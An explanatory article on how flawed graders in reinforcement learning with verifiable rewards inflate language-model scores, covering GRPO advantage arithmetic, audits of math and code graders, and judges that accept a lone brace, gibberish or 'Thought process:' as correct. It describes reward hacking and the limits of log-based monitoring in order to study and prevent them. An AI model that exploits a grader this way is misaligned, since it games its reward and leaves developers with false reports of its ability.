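# Verifier exploits hidden inside aggregate accuracy improvements

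## How graders reward training and measure its results

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, mostly mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, a grader (many papers call it a verifier) marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that passed more likely in future. Graders make mistakes, and if a grader accepts certain wrong answers, training rewards those too. The model's average score can then rise both because it solves more problems and because it gives more wrong answers that pass. The average alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from each.

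The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which set out a recipe for training open language models. Earlier methods took the reward from a second neural network that estimated how much people would like an answer. RLVR replaces that network with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made the approach famous. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards raised a model's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

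### One problem, four attempts

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. Their prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside a box, a formatting command that a program can easily find. The model being trained, called the policy, picks its words partly at random, so its attempts at the same problem differ. Egashira and colleagues sampled four attempts per problem.

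Suppose the four boxes hold 79.637, 80.637, −661.119 and −33.053. The grader extracts the number from each box and compares it with a stored reference answer. The first attempt gets reward 1 and the others get 0. The working above the box has no effect on this reward.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every attempt earns it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-R1 used, therefore converts each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the other rewards for the same problem:

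Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards are spread. In the example the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong attempt has −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, and it limits how much any single update can gain from a large change. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt has the same advantage, even if some of the steps are sound and others are mistaken.

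If all the attempts at a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A rare success gets a large advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* describes groups of 16 attempts, and a lone success in a group that size has an advantage of about +3.9. A wrong answer that the grader alone accepted would get the same +3.9, because correctness enters the formula only through the grader's verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

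### Three families of grader

The grader in the example is an answer-matching rule, which Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalises it and compares it with a reference. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the grader then typically rejects a correct answer because of its form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of an angle written as 0.5π where the reference has 90°, and "3 hours" where it has "180 minutes". Xin found even more trivial cases, in which a grader accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop.

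Code needs a different kind of grader, because two very different programs can both be correct. The usual grader runs the program on a handful of inputs and checks the outputs, which is called unit testing. Its typical error is to accept a program that fails on inputs the tests leave out. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a function that ChatGPT wrote to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. The function sorts the elements but then converts them to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. It passed the tests in HumanEval, a standard collection of 164 programming problems, because the elements happened to come out in order on the test inputs.

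The third family consists of language models that judge whether an answer agrees with the reference. They can recognise reworded or rearranged answers that a fixed rule would miss, but they can also accept text that contains no answer. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge for this task, and the policy they trained against it began to submit a single opening brace or long runs of gibberish, which the judge marked as correct. DeepSeek's researchers had avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models exploited in this way during large training runs.

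What a grader checks and who built it matter more than whether it is a rule, a test or a judge. Gupta and Joshi found exceptions in every family to the pattern that rules reject too much while tests and judges accept too much. For example, rules that check only a stand-in for the real task accept bad answers, and tests written by a language model mostly reject good programs.

### False acceptance and false rejection

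A false acceptance is a wrong answer that a grader marks correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer that a grader marks wrong. Papers usually call these false positives and false negatives. Both terms depend on a standard of correctness. In RLVR, that standard is normally the final answer alone, so a right number reached through faulty working counts as correct.

A grader can err by withholding reward from good work (a false rejection) or by rewarding bad work (a false acceptance). In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues deliberately made their grader accept any answer within 10% of the true value. Applied to the four attempts above, that rule accepts the wrong answer, 80.637. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average and standard deviation of 0.5. The wrong answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1 and the right answer's falls from +1.73 to +1, so training now pushes the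 policy towards both equally.

Two percentages describe how common false acceptances are, and they are easy to confuse. The false acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* answers that the grader accepts. Some papers instead report the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, and a grader accepts all 80 plus 5 of the 20 wrong ones, the false acceptance rate is 25%, but only about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. As a policy learns to give fewer wrong answers, the second figure can fall even if the false acceptance rate stays the same.

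### Random and systematic errors

Whether a grader's errors follow a pattern matters more than how often it errs. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Such errors mostly slow learning down. For example, if a grader randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but correct answers still earn more. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Gupta and Joshi explain that GRPO cancels the 0.2 baseline common to correct and wrong answers when it subtracts the group's average reward.

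A systematic error depends on the content of the problem and the answer. One of the graders Xin audited allows a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. It always accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, but rejects 1,001 when the reference is 1,000. More training doesn't average this error out, because 10,001 earns the same reward as the correct answer each time.

Random errors occur at the same rate whatever the policy does, but the rate of systematic errors can change during training because the policy may learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers them. For example, it can change formatting that causes the grader to reject correct answers, or include a word that the grader wrongly rewards. A low error rate measured before training is therefore weak reassurance, because it describes answers the policy gave before the reward could influence them.

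Some systematic grading errors are specific to one problem, while others are triggered by a feature that the policy could add to any answer. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the problem-specific kind in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. If the tests for one exercise miss a particular bug, every program with that bug passes and is rewarded, but the same bug may not be rewarded on another exercise.

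### What counts as an exploit

A verifier exploit is a kind of wrong answer that the training grader (the one that supplies the reward) repeatedly accepts and therefore rewards. Exploits don't have to look like cheating, though some do. Researchers have built test environments in which a policy can overwrite the program that evaluates it, copy the expected outputs into its code, or return an object that compares as equal to anything. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a "hack" as any incorrect response that the grader accepts, regardless of intent or method, and an exploit, as the term is used here, is a hack that recurs.

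Zhang's wrong programs look like genuine attempts at the exercise that happen to contain a bug. Zhang sampled programs from the same models before any reinforcement learning and found the same characteristic wrong outputs, so training did not have to teach the models to write them. In Zhang's interpretation, the weak tests fail to correct a mistake the model was already making. When a correct program and a buggy one both pass, they earn the same reward, so GRPO cannot distinguish them.

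Researchers use "exploit" in different senses. Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and they place Zhang's buggy programs among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. Zhang uses "exploitation" to mean only that the policy collects the reward. This broader sense is more useful for interpreting a test score, because an accepted wrong answer counts as a success however the policy produced it. Such answers inflate the *improvement* in the score only if they became more common.

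### Measuring the result

Researchers usually follow a training run by saving copies of the policy at intervals, called checkpoints, and testing each one on held-out problems, which are not used in training. Zhang, for example, split MBPP into 250 exercises for training and 128 for testing, trained for 400 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100. At each checkpoint, Zhang drew eight programs per held-out exercise and recorded the average pass rate. Held-out problems guard against memorisation, because storing the training answers doesn't help a policy solve them. They don't guard against a grader's mistakes if the evaluation grader, which produces the test score, has the same weakness as the training grader. For example, a tolerance that accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000 will also accept 50,001 on a held-out problem whose answer is 50,000.

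A test reports measured accuracy, the share of answers that a given grader accepts. True accuracy is the share that are correct. Changing the grader can change the measured accuracy of the same answers, but not their true accuracy. Egashira and colleagues chose arithmetic partly because the right answer to a sum can be computed exactly, which let them plot both accuracies side by side throughout training.

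On harder tasks, researchers use a reference grader, a separate and more trusted check. Huang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o re-mark answers to 1,000 training problems at every checkpoint, after confirming that its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Zhang used MBPP+, which supplies about 105 tests per exercise. Reference graders also make errors. When Zhang audited the programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, only about half were wrong. In many of the other cases, the problem was in the extra tests or how they were run.

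A training run's own logs cannot, in general, show whether the grader is accepting wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this for the simplified case of a grader that never rejects a correct answer. The reward that training maximises depends only on the total share of accepted answers, so that share and the proportion of wrong answers within it can rise together. Correctness affects the run only through the grader's verdicts, so the complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and updates would look the same whether every accepted answer was right or many were wrong. A monitor restricted to that record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to check at least some of the accepted answers by other means.

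## How measured accuracy can rise by more than true accuracy

The gap between measured and true accuracy depends on two error rates. Let A stand for the true accuracy, f for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. The grader accepts a fraction 1 − r of the correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is

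M = A(1 − r) + (1 − A)f

Rogan and Gladen used this equation in 1978 to correct estimates of how common a disease is when the screening test makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. The judge in the paper's example accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so a model that is right 40% of the time scores 54%. The same judge underrates a model whose true accuracy is above 75%, because it then wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts.

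A grader can inflate a model's score without inflating its improvement. The equation can be rewritten as M = f + (1 − f − r)A, so while both error rates stay fixed, each extra point of true accuracy adds only 1 − f − r points to the score. For the judge above, that factor is 0.6. If the model's true accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, its score rises from 54% to 66%, a gain of 12 points instead of 20. An improving model's score can therefore rise by more than its true accuracy only if f has risen or r has fallen. Either can happen even if the grader itself stays the same, because training changes the answers it marks.

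### Three parts of a gain

Multiplying out the first equation gives M = A + (1 − A)f − Ar. Here (1 − A)f is the share of *all* answers that are wrong but accepted, and Ar is the share of all answers that are correct but rejected. A change in the score therefore splits exactly into three parts:

change in M = change in A + change in (1 − A)f − change in Ar

Measured accuracy rises if the policy solves more problems, or if the grader accepts more wrong answers or rejects fewer correct ones. These changes can also offset each other, so measured accuracy stays flat if true accuracy falls by five points while false acceptances add five points.

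Shares of all answers are safer to work with than the rate f, which can rise even when the whole gain in accuracy is real. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 problems and gets 400 wrong, and the grader accepts 20 of the wrong answers. If the policy then solves 60 of the problems it had failed and nothing else changes, f rises from 5% to 5.9%, because the same 20 false acceptances are now divided by 340 wrong answers instead of 400.

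Measured accuracy can also rise because the grader rejects fewer correct answers, which is a more ambiguous kind of progress. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 answers are correct but the grader rejects 60 of them because of their format. Once the policy learns the expected format, its score rises by six points even though it solves no more problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting the final answer can by itself shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. They also cite policies that learned to put their answers in a box to satisfy Math-Verify, a widely used answer checker. Such a gain may be useful to someone who needs answers that a program can read, but it isn't an improvement in mathematics, and it stops once the grader accepts every correct answer.

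### A gain of 14 points, 8 of them false

In a hypothetical example, a grader that never rejects a correct answer (r = 0) scores a test of 1,000 problems with one answer each, so its only errors are false acceptances. Before training, 600 answers are correct, 20 are wrong but accepted, and 380 are rejected. After training, 660 are correct, 100 are wrong but accepted, and 240 are rejected. Measured accuracy rises from 62% to 76%, but true accuracy rises only from 60% to 66%. Six of the 14 points gained in measured accuracy come from additional correct answers and eight from additional false acceptances.

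The false acceptance rate rose from 5% (20 in 400) to about 29% (100 in 340). If it had stayed at 5%, the score would have reached only 67.7%.

These totals don't show what happened to individual problems. Suppose that the changes were as follows, and that the other 570 correct answers and 240 rejected ones kept their status:

| Before training | After training | Problems | Effect on accepted answers | Effect on correct answers |
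|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Correct | 90 | +90 | +90 |
| Rejected | Wrong but accepted | 50 | +50 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong but accepted | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Wrong but accepted | Wrong but accepted | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **190** | **+140** | **+60** |

Auditing only the newly credited answers understates how much of this gain is false. These are answers the grader accepts after training, on problems where it rejected the earlier answer. Of the 140 newly credited answers, 50 are false, or 36%, but the false part of the gain is 8 points out of 14, or 57%. The difference comes from the 30 problems that the policy used to solve and now gets wrong. The audit misses them because the grader accepted both the old and new answers.

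The discrepancy can be much larger. The before-and-after totals would be the same if 140 previously rejected answers became correct while 80 previously correct answers became wrong but were still accepted. Every newly credited answer would be correct, but eight of the 14 points gained would be false. The error rate among newly credited answers therefore doesn't by itself give the false share of a gain. One such published rate comes from a medical study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, where the wrong share of newly credited grading criteria grew from 39% to 65%. To find the false share of a gain, an auditor also has to check answers that the grader accepted both times.

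Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which losses of this kind occurred. Policies trained without reference answers lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Solving the equation for A might seem to avoid the need for an audit. This is the correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed:

A = (M − f) / (1 − f − r)

The correction requires the error rates for the model under test. Someone who measured f = 5% before training and reused it afterwards would estimate a true accuracy of 74.7% from the final score of 76%. The estimated gain would be 14.7 points, which is further from the true gain of six points than the uncorrected gain of 14.

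Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the same judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades. When Mistral Large graded biology answers from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test for language models, the factor 1 − f − r was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In the biology comparisons, applying one model's rates to both could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. Reusing the rates is safe if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. That assumption is unlikely to hold for two checkpoints from one training run, because training has favoured whatever answers the grader accepts.

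### How a few exposed problems disappear into an average

A problem is exposed if the grader accepts at least one wrong answer to it. False acceptances happen only on exposed problems, so the share of false acceptances can't exceed the share of exposed problems. The same limit holds when the policy answers each problem several times and the score is an average, since no problem can contribute more than its own weight. If 3% of a test's problems are exposed, false acceptances add at most three percentage points to the score.

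The limit also means that very large errors on a few problems make only a modest difference to the average. The example above requires at least 100 exposed problems, because it ends with 100 false acceptances. Suppose there are exactly 100. The 30 lost problems, the 50 that went from rejected to wrongly accepted and the 20 original false acceptances must then be those 100:

| | Measured accuracy before → after | True accuracy before → after |
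|---|---|---|
| 100 exposed problems | 50% → 100% | 30% → 0% |
| 900 other problems | 63.3% → 73.3% | 63.3% → 73.3% |
| All 1,000 problems | 62% → 76% | 60% → 66% |

The policy gets a perfect score on the 100 exposed problems but no longer solves any of them. On the others, its true accuracy has risen by ten points. Both averages rise, so neither would prompt anyone to look at the exposed problems.

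Real graders can divide problems this sharply. Xin tested off-by-one answers against 1,287 reference answers. The grader with the relative tolerance accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more and none of the rest, for an overall acceptance rate of 16.0%. On a test with the same mix of references, off-by-one answers could add at most 16 percentage points to the score.

That limit applies only to off-by-one answers. The same tolerance would accept 1,000.05 in place of 1,000, so if a policy gave slightly wrong decimal answers, problems with smaller reference answers would be exposed too. An auditor may not think to try every kind of wrong answer the verifier accepts, so more problems may be exposed than are known.

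For code, the limit on inflation can be loose. Zhang cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Inflation could therefore be large, but the audit doesn't show how often a policy would submit those solutions. If the policy can trigger an error on any problem, as with a judge that approves every answer containing a certain word, all problems are exposed and the limit doesn't constrain inflation.

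### When the reward favours a wrong answer

The example assumed that training increased the number of false acceptances. Whether GRPO pushes toward more false acceptances on a given problem depends on the other attempts in the group. Zhang used groups of eight.

Suppose the policy tries a hard problem eight times and gets it wrong every time, but the grader accepts one of the answers. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven has about −0.38. This pushes the policy strongly towards a wrong answer. With an accurate grader, all eight would have been rejected and the policy would have learned nothing from the problem.

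On an easier problem, the same wrong answer might appear beside five correct answers and two rejected ones. The grader accepts six of the eight, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.58, right or wrong, and each rejected one has −1.73. With an accurate grader, each correct answer would have had +0.77 and the exploit −1.29. The flawed grader still rewards the exploit, but it also rewards five correct answers.

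If the grader accepts all eight, every advantage is zero, so even if three were wrong, GRPO would do nothing to discourage those three. This is how the 100 false acceptances in the example could persist through further training.

If the grader accepts k of the eight attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k). Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly when it is the only attempt accepted. Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates this pattern but doesn't create it. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. With this variant, a lone accepted attempt would have an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.25 for each accepted attempt when six of eight pass.

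Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it. A wrong answer with a 1% chance per attempt appears at least once in about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

### The result for random errors, and its limit

There is a reassuring theoretical result about graders that err at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with such a grader. The outcome turns on the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers:

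J = 1 − f − r

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, J. When the grader's error rates are fixed, the measured gain is J times the true gain. Under GRPO, the expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ = √(M(1 − M)) is the standard deviation of the rewards and M is the share of attempts at the problem that the grader accepts.

The sign of J therefore determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In Rad and colleagues' model, every positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but a lower J takes longer to reach it. A grader with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

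They tested this by training a small Qwen model on Python problems and randomly flipping the grader's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, the results were in the predicted order: it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and 0.16% with J = −0.1. The runs are less informative about the claim of a common endpoint, because the noisy ones were still behind when training stopped. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that random errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

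J doesn't fully determine the result, even when a grader's errors are random. Two of Rad and colleagues' graders had J = 0.3. The one that rejected 70% of correct answers produced a model that solved 16.0% of the problems, while the one that accepted 70% of wrong answers produced a model that solved 14.6%. The paper links this difference to its formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas predict faster progress for the grader with no false rejections, which did worse.

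The divisor σ may be a better explanation. If every problem had the model's initial success rate, the grader with many false rejections would accept about 4% of answers and the other about 74%. σ would then be roughly 0.19 for the first grader and 0.44 for the second, making J/σ larger for the first.

The result doesn't hold for exploits because it assumes that all wrong answers to a problem have the same chance of being accepted. Under that assumption, no wrong answer has an advantage over another, and in Rad and colleagues' model the remaining wrong answers spread out evenly as they become rarer. An exploit does have an advantage, because it keeps passing while other wrong answers fail.

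Suppose that on one problem, 30% of a policy's attempts are correct, 10% give a particular wrong answer that the grader always accepts, and 60% give other wrong answers that it always rejects. The grader accepts one in seven wrong answers, so f is about 14% and J about 0.86. The exploit receives the same reward as a correct answer, so only the rejected 60% is at a disadvantage. Under the random-error account, all the wrong answers should disappear, including the exploit.

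Suppose training removes the rejected answers and leaves the ratio of correct answers to exploits unchanged at three to one. The policy is then correct 75% of the time and uses the exploit 25% of the time. Its measured accuracy on the problem has risen by 60 points, from 40% to 100%, while its true accuracy has risen by 45 points, from 30% to 75%. The grader accepts every wrong answer that remains, so f is now 100% and J is zero, although the grader's rules haven't changed.

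Whether the ratio would hold depends on the algorithm. It does in a version of Rad and colleagues' model that penalises each update for moving far from the current policy. In their model of plain GRPO, the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually replaces the other correct ones. The reward depends only on acceptance, so the same mathematics applies to any accepted answer, including an exploit. A single correct answer that starts at 30% would replace an exploit that starts at 10%. If the starting shares were reversed, the exploit would replace the correct answer, and the policy would finish with a score of 100% and a true accuracy of zero on that problem.

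A more general equation, known in biology as the Price equation, does cover errors that the policy can trigger. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies it to any habit that can be read off an answer, such as the use of a certain phrase. The paper shows that the change in the habit's frequency over one training step equals the covariance between whether an answer has the habit and the factor by which the step multiplied that answer's probability. A habit therefore spreads if the answers that contain it gain more probability than average, for whatever reason.

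The habit can become more common without causing the reward. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only the quality of an answer, and an unrewarded trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when it was negatively correlated. Training would favor a phrase more directly if a judge wrongly rewarded it. But the equation takes as an input how training changed each answer's probability, which is what one would want to predict. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under GRPO the largest gap in the field. Egashira and colleagues found that neither J nor the average error rate predicted the outcome of their training runs with systematic errors.

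The arithmetic shows that a score can rise by 14 points when true accuracy rises by 6, and that GRPO can reward the wrong answers that cause the gap. It doesn't show that real policies behave this way, which depends on how often they produce wrong answers that pass, whether correct answers displace them, and whether the behavior carries over to problems outside the training set. Zhang's runs are a reason not to assume that they do. Weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but false acceptances reached their long-run level within the first training steps and didn't grow after that, so they raised the reward throughout training but didn't contribute to its increase.

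## What audits of graders find before training

To test a grader without training a model, researchers can give it answers whose correctness they already know and count its mistakes. This shows which wrong answers pass, but it requires many answers with known verdicts. Xin rewrote reference answers to produce them without hand-labelling.

### Rewriting the reference answers

Xin started with 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from standard mathematics datasets, and the other 2,000 were synthetic, added because the datasets contain very few sets and intervals. Some of the 43 kinds of rewriting, such as adding a full stop, can't change an answer's meaning, so a grader that rejects the result has made a false rejection, and nobody has to adjudicate. Others, such as altering a number by one, always change the meaning, so a grader that accepts the result has made a false acceptance.

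The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one reading LaTeX (the notation in which mathematicians typeset formulas) and the other reading plain expressions. The third was a text normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's code. The fourth was a cascade, which tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. They differed widely in how many equivalent answers they accepted:

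| Grader | All reference answers | Without the synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% |

The synthetic answers affect the results more than Xin suggests. Without them, the spread narrows from 41 points to 31, and the normaliser no longer outperforms the cascade.

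The two Math-Verify configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of 31,266 equivalent rewrites. Some of that disagreement may be expected, because 8,313 of the rewrites were in forms that the plain-expression configuration isn't meant to handle. But even if the two disagreed on all of those, they must also have disagreed on about 32% of the rest. A paper that says only that it used Math-Verify therefore leaves out the configuration, which could change its results.

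Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's false rejections and 74.1% of the other's. A policy could learn to avoid these rejections, but Xin doesn't estimate how much its score would rise, because models don't produce the 43 rewrites equally often. For the same reason, a 54% acceptance rate in this audit doesn't mean a model would have 46% of its correct answers rejected.

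The cascade was the only one of the four graders that accepted off-by-one answers. It also accepted every equivalent answer except those it failed to process, so a test of equivalent answers alone might make it look like the most accurate, with only a parsing problem.

### A threshold behind the 16% rate

The cascade is the grader with the relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. An error of size e passes its numerical step when the reference R satisfies

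e / R ≤ 1/10,000, or R ≥ 10,000 × e

The threshold is therefore 10,000 for off-by-one answers, 500 for an error of 0.05 and 100,000 for an error of 10. Xin's results for off-by-one answers follow the formula exactly:

| Size of reference answer | Off-by-one answers tested | Accepted by the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 20 | 0% |
| 10 to 99 | 134 | 0% |
| 100 to 999 | 560 | 0% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 367 | 0% |
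| 10,000 to 99,999 | 131 | 100% |
| 100,000 or more | 75 | 100% |
| **All** | **1,287** | **16.0%** |

The overall rate of 16.0% reflects the mix of problems more than the grader. The only uncertainty in Xin's 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 18.1% is how many reference answers are large. No wrong whole number would pass on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000, but every off-by-one answer would pass on a set of problems whose answers all exceed 10,000.

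The average is also misleading about the effect of training. If the grader accepted off-by-one answers at random 16% of the time, training would still discourage the mistake on every problem. But with the cascade, the mistake earns no reward on 1,081 of these problems and full reward on the other 206. Xin found the threshold by sorting the results by size. Sorting them by mathematical topic might have shown only that some topics had higher error rates than others.

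A stricter tolerance would reduce the problem, but a grader of numerical answers needs some tolerance because people and models round. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of language models on calculations from hospital radiation physics, shows the drawback of allowing it. The paper measured how far tiny changes to the inputs moved each answer and set the tolerance accordingly, at 1% for most kinds of problem. It then listed 97 mistakes that a solver might make, such as leaving out a correction factor, and computed the wrong answers they would produce.

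The audit covered 180 combinations of mistake and difficulty level. In 146 of them, the typical error was at least twice the tolerance, and the grader rejected between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers. In 26, the typical error was smaller than the tolerance, and the grader rejected at most 48%. At the hardest level of one beam-calibration task, the grader never detected the omission of either of two required corrections. Whether wrong answers pass depends here on the kind of mistake, whereas in the cascade it depends on the size of the reference. In both cases, an auditor who knows the tolerance can work out in advance which errors will pass.

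### Rule graders and real answers

Huang and colleagues tested graders on answers that models wrote, rather than on rewritten references. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, with two model answers to each problem, and GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 answers. On answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model they sampled, three popular rule graders had a precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) of about 99% or more.

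The graders did less well on recall, the share of correct answers they accepted. It ranged from 95% on the easiest dataset to 78% for the simplest grader on the hardest one. On a separate set of general science questions, it was between 35% and 58%. One problem asked how many points inside a polygon lie on two diagonals. The reference answer used the notation for choosing four corners out of n, and the grader rejected the model's equivalent formula, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Recall was lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems that only those models can solve, which have complicated answers.

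A grader with 99% precision can still be exploitable. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a grader accepts 760 of those and 8 of the 200 wrong ones. Its precision is about 99%, yet it accepts 4% of wrong answers. If all 8 come from a few problems that share a flaw, the policy can learn to exploit it. The measurement also covers only models that had never trained against these graders.

### Judges that accept a single brace

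Low recall is the usual reason for adding a language model as a judge. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small one and tested it on answers a rule grader had not accepted. Fine-tuning raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, so it had improved by the standard measures.

They then tried to fool it and 15 other judges. For each of 471 problems they submitted 13 kinds of non-answer, including a single punctuation mark, 1,000 random characters, and a statement that the answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of these non-answers that some of the judges accepted. Generative judges write text before giving a verdict, while discriminative ones give it directly.

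| Judge | Type | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Generative | 44.4 | 5.5 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Generative | 23.6 | 20.8 | 12.3 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | Generative | 29.5 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier | Generative, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Generative | 18.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
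| xVerify-3B | Discriminative, fine-tuned | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning made the small judge better at marking real answers but, on average, easier to fool. In one transcript, for example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the submitted answer was a single opening brace. The judge had the reference in its prompt, so it filled in the missing number and read the brace as "{0.3}". It then reasoned that a set containing only 0.3 is equivalent to the number 0.3, and accepted the answer.

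Discriminative judges write no reasoning that could go wrong in this way, and Huang and colleagues give this as part of the reason such judges did better. But they tested only two, both from the xVerify family, so the advantage might come as much from how xVerify's developers trained them.

The rates also depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted ten empty responses, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:", to a range of judges. On a multi-subject test, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 51.4% of them on average, compared with 1.2% of the non-answers in the table above.

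The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues found that judges became much harder to fool when the prompt left out the original question. Huang and colleagues' prompt for judges without special training left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsense. So a judge's published false acceptance rate is weak evidence of the same model's rate with another prompt.

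Of the proprietary models that Zhao and colleagues tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o accepted 10.4% of the empty responses on the same test, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 each accepted less than 1%. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their reference grader. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on ordinary answers, but in Zhao and colleagues' test it accepted "Thought process:" as an answer 28.9% of the time. A reference grader that agrees with people on normal output may still fail on the strange output a policy may produce later in training.

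### Fuzzing a grader

Fuzzing is a software testing technique that looks for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to graders for arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls, which are structured requests a model makes to operate other software. Ray wrote a deliberately buggy version and a strict version of each grader and ran both on the same altered responses. A response that the buggy version accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit. For example, the buggy arithmetic grader checks the first number in a response, so if the correct answer is 12, it accepts a response that mentions 12 first but gives 15 as the final answer.

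The buggy graders accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic responses, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none. These rates don't measure how common such bugs are in practice, because Ray wrote both the bugs and the responses that trigger them. The effects of the repairs are more informative. In arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 83.3% to 23.3%. Adding a check for contradictory answers didn't lower the rate further, and a tighter numerical tolerance then removed the remaining false acceptances. For code, ignoring printed output cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

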